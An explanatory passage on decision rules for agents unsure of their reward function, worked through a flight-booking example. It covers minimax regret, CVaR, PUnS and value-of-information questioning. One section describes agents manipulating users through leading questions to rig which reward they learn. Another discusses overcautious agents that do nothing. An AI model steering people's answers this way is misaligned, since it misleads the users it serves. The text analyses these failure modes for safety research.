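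Both versions depend on where each candidate's zero is. Adding a constant to R2 doesn't affect which flight has the highest expected reward, but it can change which candidate is the worst case. The next table gives each flight's reward relative to one of the flights, which therefore scores zero under every candidate.

| Reference flight | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for C | Choice |
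|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | −50 | −25 | A |
| B | −150 | **0** | −5 | B |
| C | −175 | −25 | **0** | C |

The worst-case rule picks whichever flight is the reference. It always keeps the reference unless another option beats it under every candidate reward function. The reference therefore acts as a default, and somebody has to choose a sensible one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. The first was the starting state, which makes the robot stay where it is when the candidates disagree a lot. The second was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment, which makes it try to behave as it did there. The third compares each trajectory with all the alternatives by subtracting

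cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ))

from its score under candidate i. What remains is the log probability that a noisily rational person with that reward would choose the trajectory. With β = 0.1, the lowest probability that any candidate gives to flight C is about 7.5%, compared with 0.6% for B and practically zero for A, so this version books C.

The training behaviour worked best as a reference in their comparison. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route despite the lava. They expect the right reference to vary with the situation.

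### Limiting regret

Minimax regret compares how a policy does under each candidate with the best that the agent could have done under that candidate. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to rewards that a system knows only within limits, such as "between 2 and 5 for this action in this state". They consider worst-case planning too conservative because it can reject a policy for scoring badly under a reward that makes every policy score badly. R2 is such a reward, since its penalty for travel time lowers the scores of all three flights. Minimax regret marks a policy down under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward.

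The rule guarantees that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than its maximum regret, δ, in expected return, whichever listed reward is right. For flight C, δ is $25. If the agent may choose at random, it can lower this to about $22 by booking A one time in eight and C otherwise. That figure is an average over the random choice, so it may not reassure a traveller who takes a single trip.

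Finding such a policy is harder than averaging. The regret doesn't break down by time step, because an imaginary opponent who could pick a new reward at every step would be too powerful. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two calculations:

1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of opponents. Each opponent is a reward together with the best policy for it.
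2. Search the whole set of rewards for the opponent that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If that regret is higher than the value from step 1, add the opponent to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 takes the most computation. It needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so the exact method works only for small problems. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes the problem as intractable in general and looks for a more efficient method. Regan and Boutilier found that an approximation to step 2 kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

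In a test on 20 random decision processes with ten states and five actions each, the minimax-regret policies had much less regret under the true reward than the worst-case policies. The system also asked questions about the reward during the test, and in some versions the decision rule affected which questions it asked, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

### Averaging over the bad tail

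Instead of looking only at the single worst candidate, a rule can average over the worst share of the probability. This measure, conditional value at risk or CVaR, comes from finance. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use it for uncertain rewards. For a finite list of candidates, the formula is

CVaR_α(a) = max over σ of { σ − Σ P(Rᵢ)·max(0, σ − Rᵢ(a)) / (1 − α) }

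where 1 − α is the share of the probability that counts as the tail. With α = 0.8, the rule considers the worst 20%. For flight A, this consists of the 10% for R3, at −290, and half of the 20% for R2, at −200, so the average is −245. The formula gives the same value at σ = −200, since −200 − 0.1 × 90/0.2 = −245. B scores −170 and C scores −175, so this rule books B, as the worst-case rule does.

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, mixes the tail with the ordinary average:

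λ·E[Rᵢ(a)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_α(a)

At λ = 1 the agent maximises expected reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the tail. With λ = 0.5, A scores −188.5, B −158 and C −151, so the agent books C. It switches to B only when λ falls below about 0.21. For tasks with many steps, the problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. A related measure, which uses only the outcome at the edge of the tail, is much harder to optimise and doesn't reflect how bad outcomes get beyond that edge.

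In one test, Brown and colleagues modelled a factory machine. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the risk of a very large cost grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the middle two. They report that intermediate values of λ reduced expected reward slightly but greatly improved the tail.

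A second test shows that the choice of reference point can change the agent's route. The agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stays on white, so the agent can't tell how bad red is. When BROIL measures plain reward, even the most cautious agent takes a shortcut through a red cell, because some candidates also penalise white cells and the shortcut crosses fewer of them. The most cautious agent avoids red completely when BROIL instead measures reward relative to the demonstrator. The demonstrator never entered a red cell, so the shortcut now looks risky under candidates that penalise red.

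These are toy problems, and in the second Brown and colleagues judged the policies by the inferred posterior, not by a true reward. That comparison therefore shows that BROIL optimises its objective well, but not what happens if the posterior omits the intended reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to environments whose workings the agent doesn't know. It reports significant improvements over other imitation methods when demonstrations are scarce and the reward is highly ambiguous.

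### Sums of logarithms

Armstrong has suggested a "conservative mix" of two candidate reward functions, log(R1) + log(R2). His example is a system that can't tell whether it should make people happy or make videos of happy people. Because the logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, increasing the lower reward raises the sum more than increasing the higher one by the same amount. He expects such a system to make a lot of videos, but also to make a lot of people happy.

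Logarithms also remove the problem of scale. Multiplying a candidate by ten adds the same constant, log 10, to every option, which can't change the choice. But the logarithm needs positive numbers, so each candidate needs a zero point zᵢ. A version with probabilities would maximise

Σ P(Rᵢ)·log(Rᵢ(a) − zᵢ)

Suppose the zero point is missing the meeting altogether, which scores −300 under every candidate. The sums (with natural logarithms) are 4.89 for A, 5.03 for B and 5.14 for C, so the agent books C. Now suppose the zero point is an overnight bus that costs $120, takes nine hours and arrives late. It scores −120 under R1, −210 under R2 and −320 under R3. The sums are now 3.18 for A and 2.37 for C, so the agent books A. B's sum is undefined because B is worse than the bus under R1. C's sum is low because C is only $5 better than the bus under R1, the most probable candidate.

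The rule therefore requires choosing zero points for the reward functions instead of comparing their scales. That could be an improvement, since we can often work out what happens if we do nothing, but there may be no answer to how many points under R1 a point under R3 is worth.

The corridor robot also behaves differently if its rewards have diminishing returns. Armstrong shows that if each further turn in a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and later rewards count for less, the best policy keeps returning to both squares. He suspects that people fear agents that pursue one candidate to the extreme because human values also have diminishing returns, which the usual linear models leave out. This is plausible for his examples, friendship and fun, but less so for small sums of money, since a traveller probably values the hundredth dollar saved about as much as the first.

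### Planning with Uncertain Specifications

For some tasks, the candidates are requirements that an agent meets or fails to meet. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider a robot that has watched people set a table. If everyone put the plates down before the cutlery, this could be a rule or a coincidence. The robot holds a probability distribution over formulas in linear temporal logic, the language of "always", "eventually" and "until". Write s(φ) = 1 if the robot's behaviour satisfies formula φ, and −1 if it doesn't. There are four criteria for satisfying the whole distribution:

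- **Most likely:** maximise s(φ) for the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** maximise Σ s(φ), which counts every formula equally.
- **Minimum regret:** maximise Σ P(φ)·s(φ). Despite its name, this is expected reward, not minimax regret.
- **Chance constrained:** keep the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximise Σ P(φ)·s(φ) over those that remain.

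Shah and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a robot that must avoid one corner of a room and visit another. The corner to visit is uncertain, and three candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Under the most likely criterion, the robot makes sure to visit only the first. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both send it to all three, since nothing prevents it from visiting them all. Under the chance-constrained criterion with δ = 0.3, it drops the corner with a probability of 0.25 and makes sure to visit the other two.

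The criteria differ more when the formulas conflict. In another example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a corner that a third, with a probability of 0.8, requires. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas because it maximizes the number satisfied, while minimum regret satisfies the third. Counting formulas makes sense if each one comes from a different expert, but if they are guesses about one person, the result depends on how many variants of each guess the list contains.

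For the flights, the choice depends on how we turn the readings into requirements. If each reading accepts only its favourite flight, minimum regret picks A, with a score of 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the readings instead require a ticket under $120, a journey under eight hours and arrival before the meeting, C satisfies all three and scores 1. Requirements avoid the problem of comparing scales because every formula has the same two possible scores, but the choice of thresholds then affects which flight is picked, just as the choice of scales did.

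#### Compiling the formulas into one decision process

Since a rule such as "plates before bowl" depends on the order of past actions, Shah and colleagues add the relevant history to the state, as in the example of the matching airlines:

1. Turn each formula into a small machine whose state records what the robot still has to do or avoid.
2. Run all the machines side by side, and keep only the combinations of states that can occur.
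3. Combine these with the states of the environment.
4. Give a reward only when every machine has reached a final state, using one of the four criteria.

In one example, a formula with probability 0.3 requires visiting one place before another, and a formula with probability 0.7 requires only a visit to the second place. Their machines have four and three states, and only five of the 12 combinations can occur. Satisfying both formulas earns 1, satisfying only the more probable one earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and satisfying neither earns −1. The result is an ordinary decision process, so standard reinforcement learning can solve it. In the worst case, however, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of formulas.

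#### Setting the table

The main test was to place eight objects, three of which (a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl) had to be stacked in that order. This left 6,720 valid orders. The robot's distribution came from 30 demonstrations and contained 25 formulas, of which the correct one was only the fourth most probable. Shah and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then ran each one 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

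| Criterion | Formulas used | Combined machine states | Successes on the robot | Successes in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 of 20 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 of 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 of 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 of 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

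The most probable formula left out one of the ordering rules, and a robot that followed it alone failed about half of the time. Using the three most probable formulas together removed nearly all the failures. The correct formula ranked fourth, so these three presumably covered its rules between them. A set can therefore lead to correct behaviour without containing the correct candidate, as long as the candidates are requirements that the agent can meet together.

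The minimum-regret policy was cautious and also obeyed rules that nobody had intended, so it used fewer than a third of the valid orders (last column). That is harmless when setting a table. But *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, warns that trying to satisfy many formulas can over-constrain a task. Its robot instead asks the teacher about doubtful cases.

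### Does caution lead to inaction?

If a set contains enough candidates, every action will score badly under at least one of them, so a cautious agent might do nothing. The robot that avoided gold along with lava had a mild form of this problem. For a more serious example, suppose we add a candidate R4, under which the traveller only wanted to know the price and any booking wastes the fare. Suppose also that the trip is worth $500 before the deductions under R1, R2 and R3, and that not booking scores 0 under all four.

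| Option | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 410 |
| A | 410 | 300 | 210 | −90 | −90 | 175 |
| B | 360 | 330 | 360 | −140 | −140 | 140 |
| C | 385 | 325 | 385 | −115 | −115 | **115** |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent books nothing, and this would be true even if R4 had a probability of one in a million. The objection is correct for this rule, because adding candidates can lower an action's worst case but never raise it, so a more complete list makes the agent more timid.

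The objection is much weaker against the other cautious rules. Minimax regret counts the missed trip as a loss of up to $410 and selects flight C. If R4 has a probability of 1%, averaging over the worst 20% selects flight B, because R4 then makes up only a twentieth of that tail. Both rules count the losses from doing nothing as they would for any other action, and both still avoid flight A.

The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. In Brown and colleagues' example, a self-driving car that detects an unknown object in the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can carry on. In BROIL, the user sets the level of caution through λ. Doing nothing isn't always the safe default, and a car that plans only for the worst outcomes might never merge onto a busy motorway.

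These replies work only if the agent can estimate how much would be lost by doing nothing. The $500 in the example is an assumption about the traveller, and if the agent set it at $100, minimax regret would book nothing. None of the rules protects against a candidate missing from the list, and Brown and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee safety. A booking agent can often avoid the dilemma by asking the traveller first, but a car approaching an object in the road usually has to act before anyone could answer.

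## Asking questions that narrow the set

A booking agent that can't decide between flights A and C can ask the traveller. But questions take the traveller's time, and many answers wouldn't change the booking. So before asking, the agent has to estimate how useful the answer would be.

### Two measures of a question's worth

Expected information gain measures how much uncertainty an answer removes on average. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to Lindley's work on experiments in 1956. The uncertainty in a set of probabilities P is its entropy, measured in bits:

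H(P) = −Σ P(Rᵢ)·log₂ P(Rᵢ)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has zero. For a question q with possible answers y,

EIG(q) = H(P) − Σ P(y)·H(P after y)

Value of information measures how much the answer improves the decision. It comes from decision theory in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. If V(P) is the expected reward of the best action under the probabilities P, then

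VoI(q) = Σ P(y)·V(P after y) − V(P)

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for R1, R2 and R3, the entropy is 1.16 bits and the best booking is C, with an expected reward of −127. The table assumes that the traveller answers truthfully.

| Question | Isolates | Information gain | Expected reward after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Must you arrive before the meeting starts?" | R3 | 0.47 bits | −114.5 | $12.50 |
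| "Would you pay for a shorter trip?" | R2 | 0.72 bits | −126 | $1.00 |
| "Is the price all that matters?" | R1 | 0.88 bits | −109.5 | $17.50 |
| Any question that reveals the right candidate | all three | 1.16 bits | −108.5 | $18.50 |

The question about a shorter trip provides more information than the one about the meeting, but it is worth far less. If the traveller would pay for a shorter trip, the agent books B instead of C and gains only $5 under R2. This happens one time in five, so it is worth $1 on average. If the traveller wouldn't pay, A and C tie at −115, and the agent gains nothing over booking C without asking. By contrast, if the traveller doesn't have to arrive before the meeting, which is 90% likely, the agent can switch from C to A and gain about $13.90.

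The price question does best on both measures, but it is harder to answer reliably because the traveller has to think of everything else that might matter. Wrong answers can also reduce a question's information gain more than its value. If the traveller answers the meeting question wrongly one time in ten, its information gain falls by more than half, to 0.21 bits, and its value by about a quarter, to $9.50.

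Information gain has one advantage over value of information: it doesn't require a common scale for the candidates. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, the value of information is 1 point for the meeting question and 2 points for the shorter-trip question, so their order reverses.

Neither measure helps with candidates missing from the list. If the agent has only R1 and R2, it predicts that every traveller will say that arriving late is fine, so it gives the meeting question a value of zero. An open question, such as "What else matters to you about this trip?", could still bring up lateness, and a system like GOOD could then add a candidate that accounts for it. Dong and colleagues cite *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) as an example of drawing out preferences by prompting a model. They add that prompting alone often leads to poor questioning strategies.

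### When to ask, act or wait

Let c be the cost of interrupting the traveller and d the cost of delay. The agent compares three values:

- **Act now:** V(P).
- **Ask now:** V(P) + VoI(q) − c.
- **Wait:** V(P) + VoI(e) − d, where e is the evidence that the agent expects to have later, minus the cost of any question it asks then.

The agent picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the traveller is in a meeting, where an interruption costs $15. Asking now whether the traveller must arrive on time gives −114.5 − 15 = −129.5, which is worse than booking C at −127. If a question in the evening costs $2 and fares rise by $5 on average before then, waiting to ask gives −114.5 − 2 − 5 = −121.5, so the agent should wait.

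Estimating the value of each question separately can make an agent stop asking too early. The shorter-trip question is worth $1 at the start, but about $6.67 once the traveller has said that arriving late is fine. An agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this. Looking further ahead takes more computation, because the number of possible conversations grows quickly.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object than to ask first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the value of acting. Suppose cancellation is free, and a traveller who dislikes flight A will explain why, which costs them $10 in trouble. Only travellers with R2 or R3 object, so booking A first is worth −108.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −111.5. Asking the price question at a cost of $3 is slightly worse, at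 −112.5. But booking first works only if the traveller checks the booking while it can still be cancelled.

### Choosing between reward functions

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about the intended one, but a single written reward mostly shows which behaviour the designer likes best in one environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues instead have the designer answer a series of questions about reward functions.

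In one example, Alice is writing a reward for a flight-shopping agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. After she adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she never adds a penalty for overnight flights. The system then offers her a choice between two rewards that ignore layovers. With one, the agent would pick a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the $8 one, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

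The system can ask two kinds of question:

- **Discrete queries** offer a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment.
- **Feature queries** fix most of the weights, and the designer sets the remaining one or few, perhaps with sliders that show the effect on behaviour.

After each answer, the system updates its probabilities with the formula from inverse reward design. The sum in the denominator now covers only the rewards in the query, so it takes much less computation. The answer can also raise the probability of a reward that the query didn't include. Suppose the booking agent offers only R1, which books A, and R2, which books B. With β = 0.1, a designer who intends R3 would almost certainly pick R2, because B arrives on time. Picking R2 therefore raises the probability of R3 from 0.1 to about 0.34.

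The system chooses queries by expected information gain, which it computes as

H(answer) − average of H(answer given R)

The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that comes from the designer's own inconsistency. Without the second term, the system would favour questions that people answer almost at random. Searching every possible set of rewards would take too long, so the system builds a set one reward at a time, adding whichever increases the information gain most.

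Mindermann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. One was choosing among 100 flights with 20 random features each, and the other was moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The candidate set usually contained a million reward functions. After each of 20 queries, they measured regret in new environments.

Large queries worked best at first, because they quickly identified the best behaviour in the training environment. But after about five queries, small queries led to less regret than inverse reward design with the full set of rewards. Queries chosen for information gain did much better than random ones, and building them by adding one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries.

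The method also inferred intended rewards with hundreds of interactions between features, although the designer saw only simple linear rewards. Under the false assumption that the intended reward was linear too, the system reached low entropy but still had high regret. A system that asks questions until its entropy is low could therefore stop with the wrong reward.

A program simulated all the answers, using the same model of human error as the inference, so the experiments don't show how well people can compare rewards that each lead to behaviour they dislike. The simulated designer also didn't become less accurate as queries got larger, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. If a feature never appears in the training environment, like lava in Alice's earlier example, no query there can reveal its weight.

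### Asking across a batch of environments

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses unseen features by collecting environments that the agent encounters in use. The system picks one query for a batch of environments, and the person answers it separately for each one. The updated probabilities then carry over to the next batch.

Until the agent has learned the reward, it plans cautiously, using either the worst case at each step or the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

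On a 12-by-12 grid, active inverse reward design with a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 queries but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it in all three setups:

| Batches | Environments per batch | Queries per batch | Queries needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

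The last column is the fairer measure of human effort, because the one query in the last row needs ten answers. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, but the system then stayed uncertain. A reward can do well in one environment and badly in another, so a single answer is ambiguous.

In another experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been absent before, and the system reached the best performance after about 40 answers. The system's list already included a weight for each of these features, and the features' values were zero until they appeared. The experiment therefore shows that the system can learn the weight of a newly introduced feature, but not that it can handle a consideration missing from its list.

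Subtracting the variance itself worked better than subtracting 100 times the variance or using the worst case. The cautious agent took more predictable routes but earned much less reward while it was uncertain, and with some settings it mostly stayed near its starting point. Liampas points out the more serious danger that, if the penalty for variance is high enough, the agent might choose a harmful action with a certain reward over a good action with an uncertain one. The answers in these experiments were simulated too.

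### Language models that weigh up their questions

A language model can ask about goals that nobody has written as rewards. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) chooses the model's clarifying questions by expected information gain. It doesn't rely on the model's own probabilities for the possible solutions, which may be biased. If a booking agent avoided using its own probabilities by treating R1, R2 and R3 as equally likely, each question that separates one candidate from the other two would provide 0.92 bits, so the agent couldn't use information gain to choose among those questions.

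Dong and colleagues use value of information instead. The language model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals and predicts how a user with each goal would answer a question. It then re-estimates the probabilities for each possible answer. If no question is expected to help enough to justify asking it, the agent acts. Their tests included a version of the FlightPref task in which the agent sees five earlier choices and may ask questions before predicting the next one.

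Across four kinds of task, this method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Dong and colleagues tuned both for each task and cost. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on a guessing task where a right answer was worth 1 for animals and 10 for medical diagnoses.

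| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking. The last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions, although chance could also explain it. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses, where mistakes are more serious, than for animals. The experiments used a fixed list of questions, so they don't test whether a model can generate good ones.

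Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model write both the possible goals and the questions. Their system, REVOIR, asks a question only if the estimated value of asking is higher than that of acting, taking any later corrections into account. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, versions that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

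In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than always asking. When users could correct its answers to factual questions, REVOIR relied on them to do so and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, whereas the other methods needed more. These users were language models too, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

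### Laying out several readings

A system can also present several interpretations of a request and let the user pick. For the flight request, it could reply that flight A is cheapest but arrives late, B is fastest, and C is the cheapest that arrives on time. If the traveller picks the right flight, this reply is worth the full $18.50, minus the effort of reading it.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train models to give up to five interpretations of a request, each with its answer. Training requires the acceptable answers but not the interpretations. For ambiguous requests, the reward is recall, the share of acceptable answers that the model gives. For clear requests, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are acceptable, so a model that always gave five answers would lose reward on them.

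Full coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which the model gives every acceptable answer. All rows in this table use the same small model, Qwen3 4B, and all but the supervised row include interpretations as well as answers.

| Training | Full coverage, questions about a story | Full coverage, database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt only | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| Supervised training on answers | 20.3% | 66.4% |
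| Reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 74.1% |

Prompts that didn't mention ambiguity mostly produced a single answer. The trained model covered every reading of 49.1% of the questions in a database test it hadn't trained on. Human raters judged that about 90% of its interpretations matched the answers it gave with them.

However, on clear questions about stories its precision was only 40.7%, so it often added readings that nobody intended. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety matters, extra plausible readings are better than a wrong guess the user isn't told about. This is reasonable when an extra reading takes a few seconds to deal with, but extra readings would not help an agent that has to book one flight while the traveller is away.

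### Training a robot to ask

In *Ask-to-Act*, a task from Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, a simulated robot must fetch a particular object after a vague request such as "Bring the cup". It has to find the cups and ask yes-or-no questions about their colour, size or location. The reward for each step is

r = r₁·success + r₂·subgoal + r₃·useful question − r₄·question over budget − r₅

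where r₅ is a small cost for taking time. During training, a language model that knows the right object decides which questions are useful. The robot can't earn more by persuading anyone that it should fetch a different cup, because the simulator fixes the target in advance.

| Method | Success in new rooms | Success on new kinds of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
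| Small model trained on example runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with a text description of what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| Small model trained with the reward above | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with a complete text description | 96.2% | 94.7% |

Both versions with text descriptions also received worked examples. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters. Its success rates fell to 34.9% and 16.5% when Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded subgoals but not useful questions. It learned nothing when they rewarded only final success.

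The trained robot still asked about 2.5 times as many questions as it needed. Policies trained with a larger question budget succeeded more often but asked even more questions. The robot could use only three sentence patterns for its questions, so the results don't show that it could clarify requests in open conversation.

### How often models ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks with missing information, where they could ask the user questions at any time. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively, by which point a wrong assumption could have wasted a lot of work.

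Some missing details may have been easy to guess, so the ideal rate isn't necessarily 100%. Newer models have also replaced all three. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests 48 tasks under seven information conditions, finds that the same change to the software that runs a model can help one model and hurt another. *LHAW* (2026) therefore measures both how often an agent asks and the improvement per question, and tests how agents behave when told that questions are costly.

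More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The extra reasoning seemed to be used to write a better answer to one interpretation of the request.

Asking more often doesn't always help either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that are relevant to a software task and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In the same work, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose.

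*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much effort questions demand from the user, with a penalty for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. Human raters agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which of two conversations took more effort. Across eight models in customer-service tasks, a limit of one to three questions cut the estimated effort by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. A few good questions therefore provide most of the benefit. For the same estimated effort, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much reward from their questions as the others.

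### Steering towards an easy reward

An agent that learns its reward from answers may be able to influence them. Suppose the traveller's answer determines which reward the agent will maximise, and the agent can choose how to word its question. The best possible scores are −90 under R1, −170 under R2 and −115 under R3. A neutral question that reveals the right candidate gives an average score of −108.5. If the agent asks, "You just want the lowest fare, don't you?", and every traveller agrees, it always maximises R1 and scores −90. But it then books A for everyone, which scores −132 on average under the travellers' true rewards.

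The incentive depends on details that shouldn't matter. Adding 200 to every score under R2 doesn't change which flight is best, but it raises the best R2 score to 30. The same agent would now try to get travellers to say that their time is worth money.

An agent that treats the answer as evidence has no such incentive. If everyone agrees with the leading question, the agent learns nothing from their agreement. The probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the question has a value of zero.

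*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that separate these cases. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

- The process is **uninfluenceable** if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ. Facts about the environment fix how probable each reward is, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts.
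- The process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function that it expects to learn. Otherwise it is **riggable**.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever reward the parent names. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1.

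Suppose a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable, because the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career. It is still influenceable, though, because when the parents disagree, the reward depends on whom the child asks.

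They then trained agents on a small grid, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1 and the agent has to walk to a parent to ask. Until it asks, it maximises the average of the two rewards. The mother's answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Score by its own measure | Score under the correct reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
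| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first agent already knows what the mother will say, but walks over to her anyway because only her spoken answer changes its reward. The agent in the second row also knows the answer, and avoids asking for the same reason. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when a learning process is riggable, the rewards can be relabelled so that the agent chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every reward it might learn.

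A system can check for one symptom of rigging before it asks a question. Its probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, should average out to its current probabilities. The meeting question passes, since R1 would have a probability of zero after one answer and 0.78 after the other, and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7, the current probability of R1. When a language model estimates the probabilities again after each simulated answer, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, they may not average out this way. A question that made R1 seem more likely whatever the traveller said could then look valuable just because flights score higher under R1. Passing the check doesn't prove safety, because the child with two independent parents passes it too.

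Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, the agent could maximise the reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what people would have written. A booking agent could similarly aim for the answer the traveller would have given to a neutral question whose wording was fixed in advance.

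The agent would still have to predict that answer, and somebody would have to specify what counts as asking. The remedy also conflicts with letting people change their instructions freely. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal before the agent starts.

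## How this compares with learning rewards from preferences

A booking agent could also learn what a traveller wants by showing them pairs of flights and asking which flight in each pair is better. Preference-based reward learning fits a reward function to such choices. Developers of language models use it to train chatbots on people's judgements of pairs of responses, and call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody has to state a goal in words, but the method normally produces a single reward function, as a search over reward programs does.

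### From choices to a fitted reward

The usual assumption is again noisily rational choice, here in its two-option form, the Bradley-Terry model. For outcomes X and Y,

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(X) − R(Y))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. When rewards are in dollars, 1/β is the "choice noise", also in dollars. If this is $25, people pick an option that is $25 better 73% of the time, one that is $50 better 88% of the time, and one that is $100 better 98% of the time.

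Training has three stages:

1. Collect pairs of outcomes and record which one people prefer.
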